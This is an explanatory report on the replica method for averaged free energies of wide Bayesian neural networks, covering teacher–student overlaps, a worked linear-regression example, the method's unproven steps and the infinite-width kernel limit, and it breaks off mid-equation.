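# The replica method for free energies of wide Bayesian neural networks

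## What is the free energy of a Bayesian neural network?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fitted value for each weight. The distribution comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and divides the product by a constant so that the total probability is one. The prior is the distribution of the weights before any data arrive, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed labels for each choice of weights. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the constant. Most of what we would want to know about the network's learning follows from the free energy, but it is very hard to compute for a large network. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, is a way to calculate the average free energy over random datasets when the network is very wide.

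### The network and its posterior

The simplest case has one hidden layer. An input x with d components feeds k hidden neurons, and the output is

f(x; θ) = (1/√k) Σᵢ vᵢ σ( (1/√d) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ ),

where i runs over the neurons and j over the input components. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity such as tanh, W is the k × d matrix of inner weights, v holds the k readout weights, and θ stands for all k(d + 1) of them together. The square roots keep the numbers in range. A sum of d independent terms of order one and random sign has a typical size of √d, so dividing by √d gives every neuron an input of order one however large d becomes. The factor 1/√k does the same for the output.

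Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, study this network with independent weights of unit variance under the prior, standard Gaussian ones for instance. Their main example of a label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ, so the likelihood of a label y is exp(−(y − f(x; θ))²/2Δ)/√(2πΔ). For a dataset D of n examples (xₘ, yₘ), the posterior is

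P(θ | D) = P(θ) ∏ₘ P(yₘ | xₘ, θ) / Z(D), with Z(D) = ∫ dθ P(θ) ∏ₘ P(yₘ | xₘ, θ).

Statisticians call Z the evidence or marginal likelihood, and physicists call it the partition function. *High-dimensional inference* (Barbier, 2020) describes this integral as often the main computational bottleneck in Bayesian inference. The integral has many dimensions even for a network that is small by modern standards. For one of the networks that Barbier and colleagues simulate, with d = 150 and k = 75, it runs over 11,325 weights.

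### Energy against entropy

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T occupies a configuration of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). This is the Boltzmann distribution, and the posterior already has its form. Take as the energy

E(θ) = (1/2Δ) Σₘ (yₘ − f(xₘ; θ))².

The posterior is then proportional to P(θ) exp(−E(θ)), a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1 in which the prior sets the initial weight of each configuration. Some papers write the same distribution by leaving Δ out of the energy and treating it as the temperature. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) uses half the summed squared error as the energy, with an inverse temperature β in place of 1/Δ.

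The free energy is generally defined as −(1/β) ln Z, while ln Z alone is called the free entropy. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, calls the prefactor "mostly historical", and at β = 1 the two quantities differ only in sign. Both grow with the size of the problem, so theorists normalize them. This report divides by n to get a free energy per example.

Taking the logarithm of the posterior and averaging it over the posterior itself (angle brackets denote this average) gives

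−ln Z = ⟨E⟩ + KL(posterior ‖ prior) + (n/2) ln(2πΔ).

The last term is a constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the posterior equals the prior and grows as the data narrow the posterior. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) calls the negative of this divergence the "entropy of learning", which gives the formula the physicist's form, "energy minus temperature times entropy". The posterior is the distribution over the weights that minimizes the sum of average energy and divergence. Weights that fit the data slightly worse can therefore still dominate if there are vastly more of them. As n grows, the energy counts for more, and the balance between energy and entropy may shift abruptly. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) traces phase transitions in learning to this competition.

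The free energy can be calculated exactly in a simple model with one weight. Let w have a standard Gaussian prior, and let the only observation be y = w + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance Δ. Then Z is a zero-mean Gaussian density of variance 1 + Δ evaluated at y, and the free energy is −ln Z = ½ ln(2π(1 + Δ)) + y²/(2(1 + Δ)). With thousands of weights inside a nonlinear function, no such formula exists, so we have to use approximations or large-size limits.

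The posterior is also connected to ordinary training. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, known as Langevin dynamics, eventually settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−loss/T). A penalty on squared weights in the loss acts as a Gaussian prior. Real training runs may not last long enough to settle into this distribution.

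### Random datasets and a teacher

Z depends on the dataset, so each dataset has its own free energy. Typical-case analysis treats the data as random, like the couplings in a disordered magnet, to find the free energy that nearly all large datasets share. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging when its fluctuations between datasets vanish as the system grows.

Such an analysis needs a rule that generates the data, and the usual one is the teacher–student setting. A teacher network with weights θ⁰ assigns noisy labels to random inputs. The student is the Bayesian network, which receives the inputs and labels but not θ⁰. If the student's architecture, prior and noise model are those that produced the data, the setting is matched, or Bayes-optimal. The matched setting is appealing because, as Barbier points out, no algorithm can do better on average than this student, even with unlimited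 running time. In *Statistical physics of inference*, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) adopt it because the link between inference and physics is clearest there, not because they think the Bayesian approach is more correct than others.

Real datasets have no teacher. Barbier and colleagues argue that learning a network target should still be informative about learning in general, because neural networks can represent very general functions. This argument is only partly convincing, since a teacher with independent random weights is a rather special function, even if its architecture could express almost any other.

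The quantity to compute is then the average of ln Z over datasets, which physicists call the quenched average. Averaging Z first and then taking the logarithm is much easier but can give a badly wrong answer. The standard example is the perceptron, a single neuron that classifies inputs by the sign of a weighted sum. Suppose it receives n random inputs with coin-flip labels, and let Z be the fraction of weight space that gets every label right. Any given choice of weights succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the average of Z is 2⁻ⁿ for every n. Yet when d is large and n exceeds 2d, almost no dataset has a solution. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* concludes that a few training sets with unusually large solution volumes must account for the average. Taking the logarithm before averaging suppresses such outliers, and the replica method computes the average of ln Z through an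 identity involving powers of Z.

Classical learning theory instead proves worst-case bounds, for instance using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many labellings a model can fit. These bounds need far weaker assumptions about the data, but Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that they often fail to explain how networks with more weights than examples behave in practice.

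### What the free energy determines

Z is the probability density of the observed labels before the network has learned anything from them. By the chain rule of probability, ln Z equals the sum, over the examples, of the log-probability that the network gives each label after learning from only the earlier examples. When two priors or two widths are compared on the same dataset, the one with the lower free energy has therefore predicted the labels better. Statisticians use Z, which they call the evidence, in this way to choose between models.

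In the matched setting the averaged free energy also measures information. Write fₙ for the free entropy per example, the average of ln Z divided by n. For Gaussian noise, Barbier and colleagues obtain

I(θ⁰; D)/n = −fₙ − ½ ln(2πeΔ),

where I is the mutual information between the teacher's weights and the dataset. The term −fₙ is the entropy of the labels, per example, once the inputs are known, and the other term removes the part that is mere noise. In the single-weight case above the result is ½ ln(1 + 1/Δ), which is large when the noise is small. The same quantity is the average drop in the entropy of the weights from prior to posterior. For inner weights that can only be +1 or −1, it cannot exceed ln 2 per weight, and so the information gained from additional data must eventually run out.

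Differentiating the free energy gives other quantities. With β explicit and constants ignored, the derivative of −ln Z with respect to β is the average training loss. For another observable, one adds it to the exponent with a small coefficient h, differentiates with respect to h, and sets h to zero. Baglioni and colleagues note that this method gives both training and test errors.

The most useful observables are overlaps. Take two independent samples, a and b, from the posterior for one dataset. Because they are copies of the same network with the same data, physicists call them replicas. The overlap between neuron i of one and neuron j of the other is

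(1/d) Σₗ Wᵃᵢₗ Wᵇⱼₗ,

with l running over the input components. For weights of unit variance it is close to 1 when the two neurons have nearly identical weights, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Putting the teacher in place of one replica gives the student–teacher overlap. A perceptron has just one overlap of each kind, q between two samples and r between a sample and the teacher. With little data q is small, because very different weights remain plausible, and it rises as the data pin the weights down. Overlaps are the usual order parameters of these models, meaning the few numbers or functions that fix the free energy when the system is large.

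They fix the test error as well. On a fresh input, let λ⁰ be the teacher's output and λ¹ and λ² the outputs of two posterior samples. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average output over the posterior. Expanding the square gives its error in excess of the noise Δ:

E[(λ⁰)²] − 2E[λ⁰λ¹] + E[λ¹λ²].

In the matched setting, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from another posterior sample. The two products therefore have equal averages, and the excess error simplifies to E[(λ⁰)²] − E[λ⁰λ¹]. For Gaussian inputs, these averages are functions of the readout weights and the overlaps. Barbier and colleagues show that predicting with a single posterior sample instead of the posterior average exactly doubles the excess error.

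Classification works similarly. For the perceptron, *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives the Bayesian probability of misclassifying a new input as (1/π) arccos(r/√q). This probability is 1/2 when r = 0 and 0 when q = r = 1. For a network with several hidden units, *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) tracks the two overlaps and the squared norm of the weights for each unit, and computes the test error from the joint Gaussian distribution of the teacher's and student's outputs.

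### From spin glasses to several kinds of infinite width

The replica method came from the study of spin glasses, magnets whose random couplings pull each atomic moment in conflicting directions. It was not rigorous, but mathematicians later confirmed its predictions for the best-known spin glass, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model (*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, 2025). Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, date the modern link with neural networks to 1982, when John Hopfield published a model of associative memory that could store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns any choice of connections could store. She computed the typical volume of perceptron weights that classify a set of random patterns correctly, and found that it shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight, or about 0.83 if the weights are binary.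 *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* later proved the volume formula. In the early 1990s physicists extended this work to committee machines, which add up the outputs of a few perceptrons, and discovered specialisation, in which individual student neurons start to align with individual teacher neurons beyond a critical amount of data. *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines* then considered a large number of neurons, k, and found a storage capacity of (16/π)√(ln k), which grows extremely slowly with width. Meanwhile, Radford Neal's 1996 work took a different approach, letting the width of a network with random weights go to infinity. By the central limit theorem, the network's output then becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

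A large committee machine and Neal's network are both "infinitely wide", but they behave quite differently. Their behavior depends on how fast k grows compared with d and n, and on the order of the limits.

| How the sizes grow | What the limit keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| k much larger than n (kernel limit) | A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, which makes prediction a standard regression problem | Feature learning: the hidden layers represent the data in the same way whatever the labels are |
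| k, d and n in proportion, with α₁ = n/d and γ = k/d (proportional regime) | Effects of finite width, often in a few scalar order parameters | Recovery of the teacher's neurons, because examples are far scarcer than weights |
| k like d and n like d², with α₂ = n/d² (quadratic-data regime) | Specialisation in an expressive network, with about as many examples as weights | Mathematical simplicity: whole matrices enter the calculation |
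| d and n to infinity first, k afterwards | Specialisation, with overlap matrices that stay small while d grows | Expressive power: the output depends on very few directions in input space |

A finite network does not belong to any one of these limits. With d = k = 1,000, it has about a million weights. Two thousand training examples would suggest the proportional regime and a million would suggest the quadratic-data regime, while the kernel limit would need far fewer than a thousand. Theorists disagree about which limit is the better guide. Baglioni and colleagues object to the kernel limit because the width of realistic networks is typically not large compared with the number of examples. They work in the proportional regime, and expect limits with faster-growing datasets to be extremely difficult to study for non-random data. Barbier and colleagues prefer the quadratic-data regime. One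 of their arguments is that the most compute-efficient way to train large language models also increases weights and training data in equal proportion, although they grant that such models are far more intricate than this network.

In the mean-field scaling, the readout has a factor of 1/k instead of 1/√k, so the network has to change its hidden layer substantially to produce labels of order one. An infinitely wide network with this scaling still reduces to a kernel method, but the kernel depends on the data.

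## How does the replica trick compute the average of a logarithm?

Averaging Z over random datasets is fairly easy. Z is an integral over the weights, and the average can move inside it. For fixed weights, the likelihood is a product over examples. The examples are independent for a fixed teacher, so the average of this product is a one-example average raised to the power n. This method doesn't work for log Z, because the logarithm is applied after the integral, and the logarithm of an integral does not split into simpler terms.

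As the perceptron example showed, averaging Z before taking the logarithm can go badly wrong. Write E for the average over datasets. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives E[ln Z] ≤ ln E[Z], and the shortcut yields only an upper bound. Bayesian linear regression shows how loose the bound can be. The network is a single linear neuron, f(x) = w·x/√d, with a standard Gaussian prior on the d weights, and the setting is matched, with Gaussian label noise of variance Δ. For given inputs the n labels are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and a covariance matrix C, whose entries are xₗ·xₘ/d, plus Δ on the diagonal. Z is this Gaussian density evaluated at the observed labels, and the average of any power of it over the labels is a Gaussian integral:

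(1/s) ln E[Zˢ] = −½ ln det(2πC) − (n/2) ln(1 + s)/s.

At s = 1 the last term is −0.347n. In the true average of ln Z it is −0.5n, so the bound is too high by about 0.153 per example. With 1,000 examples, E[Z] exceeds a typical Z by a factor of e¹⁵³. The excess comes from datasets whose labels happen to have half their usual variance. These datasets have a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴², but their Z is e²⁵⁰ times the typical value, which is enough to outweigh their rarity.

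### The identity

The replica method starts from

E[ln Z] = lim (s → 0) of (1/s) ln E[Zˢ].

The identity follows from expanding Zˢ = exp(s ln Z) as 1 + s ln Z + terms of order s². Averaging, taking the logarithm and dividing by s leaves E[ln Z] plus terms that vanish as s goes to 0. The identity is exact for a network of any size, provided the averages exist. In the regression formula, ln(1 + s)/s rises from 0.693 to 1 as s falls from 1 to 0, which closes the gap. A small power works because it compresses the range of Z. At s = 0.01, a dataset on which Z is e²⁵⁰ times larger than usual contributes only about 12 times as much to the average as an ordinary one, far too little to offset a probability of 10⁻⁴².

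*Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) traces the trick to the mathematician Mark Kac in 1968 and its fame to Giorgio Parisi's 1980s work on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. Theorists still use it in this form, for instance in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026). Others write (E[Zˢ] − 1)/s, which has the same limit.

The identity alone does not make the calculation easier, since E[Z⁰·⁰¹] is no simpler than E[ln Z]. But E[Zˢ] is easier to compute when s is a positive whole number. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (2025) describes Zˢ as the partition function of a "supersystem" made of s copies of the original network, so the average can again move inside the integral over all their weights. The method computes E[Zˢ] for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, finds a formula in s, and then applies it near s = 0.

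The power s also determines which datasets dominate E[Zˢ]. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) assumes that the free entropy obeys a large deviation principle, which means that the probability of an atypical value falls exponentially with the size of the system. If ln Z = dφ has probability of about exp(−d I(φ)), where the rate function I is zero at the typical φ and positive elsewhere, then E[Zˢ] is roughly the largest value of exp(d[sφ − I(φ)]) over φ. A positive s gives more weight to datasets with unusually large Z, and as s falls to zero the maximum moves to the typical φ. In linear regression, the datasets that dominate E[Zˢ] have labels with 1/(1 + s) of the usual variance.

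### From copies of the network to overlaps

For a whole number s, Zˢ is a product of s integrals, each with its own weights but all with the same dataset. The labels depend on the teacher's weights, so the average runs over those too. In the matched setting the teacher enters the formula as just one more copy, which theorists number 0:

E[Zˢ] = ∫ ∏ₐ dθᵃ P(θᵃ) · [ Eₓ ∫ dy ∏ₐ P(y | x, θᵃ) ]ⁿ, with a = 0, 1, …, s.

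The bracket is the contribution of one example, averaged over its input x and label y.

The student replicas are independent for a fixed dataset, but averaging over datasets removes the dataset from the formula and makes the replicas interact. Ringel and colleagues illustrate this with a single variable f of energy f²/2 − mf, where m is a random number with variance σ². For a given m, copies of f are independent. Averaging over m adds the term (σ²/2) Σ fᵃfᵇ to the exponent, summed over all a and b, which makes copies more likely to have the same sign. The copies are correlated because each carries information about m. If one is large and positive, m was probably positive, so the others probably are too. Replicas of a neural network resemble one another because they have all learned from the same dataset.

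The interaction takes a simple form in linear regression. Let λᵃ = wᵃ·x/√d be the output of replica a on a random input. For Gaussian inputs and fixed weights, the s + 1 outputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances

Qᵃᵇ = wᵃ·wᵇ/d,

so the bracket depends on the weights only through these overlaps. In a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, the outputs of the replicas are not exactly Gaussian, and the calculation needs a further assumption. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, conjecture that any finite number of replicas have jointly Gaussian outputs when width, input dimension and data grow in proportion. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) also assumes Gaussian outputs for larger datasets, where the covariance between replicas has a more complicated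 dependence on the weights.

The next step replaces the integral over d(s + 1) weights by an integral over the (s + 1)(s + 2)/2 distinct overlaps. For each pair of replicas one inserts a delta function, which is zero unless Qᵃᵇ matches the weights, and writes it as an integral over a conjugate variable Q̂ᵃᵇ:

δ(dQᵃᵇ − wᵃ·wᵇ) ∝ ∫ dQ̂ᵃᵇ exp[−Q̂ᵃᵇ(dQᵃᵇ − wᵃ·wᵇ)],

where Q̂ᵃᵇ runs along the imaginary axis. This seems to add variables for no reason, but wᵃ·wᵇ is a sum over d components, and its exponential is a product over them. The integral over all the weights is therefore the d-th power of an integral over one component per replica. Up to factors that do not matter for large d,

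E[Zˢ] ≈ ∫ dQ dQ̂ exp( d [ S(Q, Q̂) + α₁ U(Q) ] ),

S = −Σ Q̂ᵃᵇQᵃᵇ + ln ∫ ∏ₐ dwᵃ P(wᵃ) exp( Σ Q̂ᵃᵇ wᵃwᵇ ),

U = ln ∫ dy E_λ ∏ₐ P(y | λᵃ).

The sums run over pairs with a ≤ b, and each wᵃ in S is now a single number. The entropic part S, at its stationary point in Q̂, measures how much of the prior's volume has the overlaps Q. The energetic part U measures how well replicas with those overlaps can account for the same label. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) puts the sum Σ Q̂ᵃᵇQᵃᵇ in a separate "trace" potential instead of in S, but the calculation is the same. Raising the overlaps improves the fit but reduces the available volume, so energy and entropy still compete, now as functions of a few numbers.

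The whole exponent is proportional to d, so when d is large, the region around one stationary point, the saddle point, dominates the integral, and ln E[Zˢ]/d tends to the value of S + α₁U at that point. With s = 2, there are three replicas including the teacher, so we need to find only six overlaps and six conjugate variables, however many weights the network has.

This is still not a formula in s, because the number of unknowns changes with s. Cui remarks that at s → 0 one would have to optimize over a "non-integer, vanishing number of order parameters". The standard solution is to guess the form of the matrix Q. The replica-symmetric guess is that all student replicas have the same norm, all pairs of them have the same overlap, and each has the same overlap with the teacher. With this guess, s appears in the exponent as an ordinary number rather than as the size of a matrix, so one can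 keep the terms proportional to s, divide by s, and let s go to zero.

### Bayesian linear regression in full

In the matched setting, the teacher is equivalent to one more replica, so all overlaps between different replicas have the same value q, with a single conjugate variable r. (For the perceptron, r denoted the overlap with the teacher, which here equals q.) As s → 0, the diagonal entries Qᵃᵃ tend to the prior variance, 1, and their conjugates tend to 0. The order-s result depends on these entries and their conjugates only through their limits, so we can substitute the limits immediately.

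There are s(s + 1)/2 pairs among the s + 1 replicas, so the first part of S is −s(s + 1)qr/2. The integral in S contains the factor exp(r Σ wᵃwᵇ), summed over a < b, which ties the replicas together. A Gaussian identity undoes this. For a standard Gaussian variable z and any number t, exp(rt²/2) is the average of exp(√r zt) over z. Taking t to be the sum of all the wᵃ turns the integral into

E_z [ ∫ dw P(w) exp(√r zw − rw²/2) ]ˢ⁺¹ = (1 + r)^(−s/2) (1 − sr)^(−1/2).

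The replicas no longer interact, but they all share the random number z. To first order in s, the logarithm of the right-hand side is (s/2)[r − ln(1 + r)].

The energetic part is similar. Outputs with variance 1 and covariance q have the form λᵃ = √q v + √(1 − q) uᵃ, where v is a standard Gaussian variable common to all replicas and each uᵃ is a private one. Integrating over uᵃ leaves, for each replica, a Gaussian density for the label, with mean √q v and variance Δ + 1 − q. Multiplying s + 1 of these densities and integrating over y gives

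[2π(Δ + 1 − q)]^(−s/2) (1 + s)^(−1/2),

whose logarithm is −(s/2)[ln 2π(Δ + 1 − q) + 1] to first order in s. Adding the pieces, with the factor α₁ = n/d in front of the energetic one, and dividing by s gives the free entropy per weight:

E[ln Z]/d → −qr/2 + [r − ln(1 + r)]/2 − (α₁/2)[ln 2π(Δ + 1 − q) + 1].

The right-hand side must be stationary in both variables. Its derivative with respect to q vanishes when r = α₁/(Δ + 1 − q), and its derivative with respect to r vanishes when q = r/(1 + r).

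In these two equations, learning a weight from the whole dataset is equivalent to observing it once, multiplied by √r, with unit Gaussian noise. The posterior variance after such an observation is 1/(1 + r), which equals 1 − q. *The adaptive interpolation method* (2017) describes r as an effective signal-to-noise ratio. Each of the α₁ examples per weight contributes 1/(Δ + 1 − q) to r, because the label noise Δ and the remaining uncertainty about the other weights, 1 − q, both obscure the weight. As the network learns, that uncertainty shrinks, so each example becomes more informative.

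Eliminating r gives a quadratic equation for the weight error ε = 1 − q, the mean squared error per weight of the posterior mean:

ε² + (Δ + α₁ − 1)ε − Δ = 0.

For α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5 this is ε² + 1.5ε − 0.5 = 0, whose positive root is ε = (√17 − 3)/4 = 0.281, so q = 0.719 and r = 2.562. Iterating the two saddle-point equations from q = 0 gives q = 0.571, 0.683 and 0.710 in the first three steps and converges to the same solution. The three terms of the free entropy are −0.9212, 0.6457 and −2.5904, and they sum to −2.866. Because the model is linear and the inputs have unit variance, ε is also the test error in excess of the noise.

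The bound from ln E[Z] would be −2.559, which is too high by (α₁/2)(1 − ln 2) = 0.307 per weight. Reversing the sign of the free entropy, −2.866, and subtracting the entropy of the noise gives a mutual information of 0.721 nats per weight between the teacher and the dataset. *The adaptive interpolation method* gives a formula for this information with an arbitrary prior, although its theorem covers only discrete priors. With the Gaussian prior, that formula also gives 0.721, which is a further check on the replica formula.

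With one weight and two examples (d = 1), the average of ln Z can be computed exactly from a standard integral. It equals −2.815, which is already close to its limiting value. The weight error is 0.335, almost a fifth larger than its limiting value.

For linear regression one could avoid replicas altogether, because E[ln Z] requires only the average of ln det C, which random matrix theory can supply. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that replica-symmetric calculations are known to agree with rigorous methods for a broad class of random-matrix traces. Replicas become useful when the output is nonlinear or the prior is not Gaussian, since the same steps still apply. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, have the general form

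ψ(r) + α₁Ψ(q) − qr/2,

to be minimized over r and then maximized over q. Here ψ depends only on the prior and Ψ only on the way labels arise from the neuron's input. A Gaussian prior gives ψ(r) = [r − ln(1 + r)]/2, and Gaussian noise on a linear output gives the logarithmic term above. They also proved the formula for a large class of priors and outputs.

### Continuing from whole numbers

The derivation has three steps that nobody has justified in general. The first is the continuation from whole-number values of s to s near 0. Gabrié (2019), in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*, calls this continuation, together with the exchange of limits, "a priori risky".

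The values of a function at the positive integers do not determine its values elsewhere. Ringel and colleagues point out that one can always add sin(πs), which is zero at every whole number. Near s = 0 it is approximately πs, so adding it would change the predicted E[ln Z] by π. They advise taking the simplest continuation, which treats s in the formula as a real number, and say this is typically sufficient.

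By Carlson's theorem, the continuation is unique if the moments grow more slowly than exp(π|s|) for complex s with a positive real part. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (Ogure and Kabashima, 2008) discusses the theorem at length. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model violates the condition, since its moments grow like the exponential of |s|². It was conjectured that this violation explains why the replica-symmetric solution fails at low temperature, but Ogure and Kabashima found a different cause in their own models.

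Carlson's condition holds for a Bayesian network with Gaussian label noise. The likelihood of a single label never exceeds 1/√(2πΔ), so (2πΔ)^(n/2) Z lies between 0 and 1. The average of its s-th power then has absolute value at most 1 for every complex s with a non-negative real part. The exact whole-number moments therefore determine E[ln Z] uniquely for any finite network of this kind, whatever its depth or width.

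The calculation gives only the leading behaviour of the moments for large d, and an error that is small at whole numbers need not remain small at zero. *Replica Approach in Random Matrix Theory* (2009) argues that a controlled continuation needs an exact calculation at the whole numbers, and attributes several pathological results in random matrix theory to early work that neglected this requirement. *Another critique of the replica trick* argues that the continuation used in a calculation of energy-level correlations in disordered metals does not exist.

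Linear regression has a mild form of this problem. The expression (1 − sr)^(−1/2) is finite only for s below 1/r, which is 0.39 at the parameters above, so the simplified formula fails at every positive whole number s. The true saddle point at s = 1 has non-zero conjugates for the diagonal overlaps, and these make the integral converge. The first-order term at s = 0 is still correct. Ringel and colleagues find a similar divergence in their one-variable model and disregard it because they need only small s.

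### Exchanging the two limits

The identity requires taking s → 0 at fixed d, and then d → ∞. The saddle-point method applies only when d is large, so the replica calculation takes d → ∞ first and s → 0 afterwards. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) writes out this exchange of limits, and *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* lists it among the method's heuristic steps.

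The exchange can fail even when the continuation is unique. Ogure and Kabashima studied a random energy model, a simplified spin glass in which 2ᴺ states have independent random energies. Each energy is distributed like the number of heads in M coin tosses, minus M/2. Carlson's theorem applies at every finite N. Take M = 2N and an inverse temperature of 4. As N grows, the moments at all whole numbers s ≥ 1 follow one formula,

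(1/N) ln E[Zˢ] → ln 2 + 2 ln cosh(2s).

At s = 0 the formula gives ln 2, but the correct value is 0, because Z⁰ is 1 for every set of energies. Dividing the formula by s would then give an infinite free entropy as s goes to 0. Below s ≈ 0.52 the true limit is a different function, 3.12s, so the free entropy per N is 3.12. At finite N a single smooth function interpolates between the two, but the limit has a kink, and no formula derived at whole-number s carries over to the other side.

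*Exact Analytic Continuation with Respect to the Replica Number* found the same behaviour in a close variant of the model and concluded that Carlson's theorem is not necessarily useful for validating the replica method. The kink occurs where atypical sets of sampled energies stop dominating E[Zˢ]. Linear regression has no kink because the dominant datasets have a label variance of 1/(1 + s) times the usual value, which changes smoothly down to s = 0.

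### Choosing the ansatz

The last unproved step is the pattern chosen for Q, which physicists call the ansatz. Replica symmetry does not follow from the usual argument that the replicas are interchangeable in E[Zˢ]. Interchangeability makes the exponent symmetric under permutations of the replicas, but a symmetric function can have its extremes at asymmetric points. For example, x⁴ − x² does not change when x becomes −x, yet its minima are at x = ±1/√2 and not at 0. The correct saddle point may likewise have several different values of the overlap, in which case the replica-symmetric formula still gives a definite value for the free entropy, but the value is wrong.

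The limit s → 0 also removes the usual way of choosing between candidate saddle points. At a whole number s, the dominant saddle point is the one with the largest exponent. But s student replicas form s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and this number is negative for s between 0 and 1, so terms that sum over pairs change sign and a maximum may become a minimum. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) has a minimum in its formula at whole numbers but a saddle point in its final formula, and attributes the change to the "hazardous" limit. Choosing between candidates then requires another criterion, such as stability against small changes that break the symmetry, or a comparison with simulations.

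According to Cui, replica symmetry always holds for convex problems. For other problems it is an assumption, though one that agrees well with numerical experiments in most of the settings studied. Gabrié states that in the matched setting the correct ansatz is always replica symmetric, whether or not the problem is convex. Linear regression with a matched Gaussian prior satisfies both conditions. For a network with a trained hidden layer, the problem is not convex, so replica symmetry has to be justified by the match between teacher and student.

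## What is left for replicas to do when the width goes to infinity first?

When the width k goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, ln Z becomes an explicit function of the inputs and labels that can be computed without replicas. Averaging this function over random datasets is still hard, because it depends on the inputs through the inverse and determinant of a large random matrix. The replica method computes this average, and the result predicts how the test error falls as the number of examples grows.

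### From hidden neurons to a Gaussian process

Fix the inputs and draw the weights from a Gaussian prior. The input to a hidden neuron, h(x) = w·x/√d, is then Gaussian, and its covariance between two network inputs x and x′ is x·x′/d. The output of the network is 1/√k times a sum of k terms vᵢσ(hᵢ(x)), which are independent and identically distributed. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any fixed set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as k grows, with mean zero and covariance

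K(x, x′) = E[σ(h(x)) σ(h(x′))].

This function is the kernel. In a deeper network, the inputs to the second hidden layer are themselves sums over many neurons, so they are Gaussian too, and the argument repeats layer by layer:

K⁽⁰⁾(x, x′) = x·x′/d,

K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ(u) σ(u′)],

where u and u′ are zero-mean Gaussian variables with variances K⁽ˡ⁾(x, x) and K⁽ˡ⁾(x′, x′) and covariance K⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′). A network with L hidden layers has the kernel K = K⁽ᴸ⁾. Each step is a two-dimensional integral, and for some nonlinearities it has a closed form. For the error function erf, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, Ringel and colleagues give

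K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin( 2K⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) / √[(1 + 2K⁽ˡ⁾(x, x))(1 + 2K⁽ˡ⁾(x′, x′))] ).

Two inputs of squared length d at an angle of 60 degrees start with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. One hidden layer changes these to 0.465 and 0.216, and a second changes them to 0.320 and 0.144. The correlation between the two outputs therefore falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.466 and then to 0.450, and calculating these values requires no labels.

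### The free energy of one dataset

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the n training inputs. We can therefore replace the integral over all the weights by an integral over n outputs, whose prior is Gaussian with an n × n covariance matrix K. Adding Gaussian noise of variance Δ to these outputs gives labels that are jointly Gaussian with covariance K + ΔI, where I is the identity matrix. Z is this Gaussian density evaluated at the vector y of observed labels:

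−ln Z = ½ yᵀ(K + ΔI)⁻¹y + ½ ln det(K + ΔI) + (n/2) ln 2π.

For one example with K = 1, this is the free energy of the single-weight model. The formula is exact for any n when k is infinite, and evaluating it takes roughly n³ operations. The first term is small if the labels resemble a typical draw from the prior. The second term is large if the prior spreads over many different label vectors, so it penalizes networks that could have fitted almost anything.

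The posterior over outputs is Gaussian too. At a new input x, its mean is k(x)ᵀ(K + ΔI)⁻¹y, where k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is also the solution of kernel ridge regression, which minimizes the squared training error plus Δ, called the ridge, times a penalty on rough functions. Results about the average prediction in kernel ridge regression therefore apply to infinitely wide Bayesian networks.

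For a vector f of outputs, the penalty ½ fᵀK⁻¹f is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the prior probability that random weights produce f. Ringel and colleagues interpret this as an entropy. Vastly more weight settings produce functions with a small penalty than functions that fit the training data and behave erratically elsewhere. In their view, this explains why a network with far more weights than examples need not overfit.

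### Averaging over datasets

*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) used replicas to average the inverse matrix over random inputs. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extended the calculation to the whole partition function, with noisy labels and with targets that the kernel cannot fully express.

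Both papers start from the eigenfunctions of the kernel. If p(x) is the distribution of the inputs, these are the functions φⱼ that satisfy

∫ dx′ p(x′) K(x, x′) φⱼ(x′) = ηⱼ φⱼ(x),

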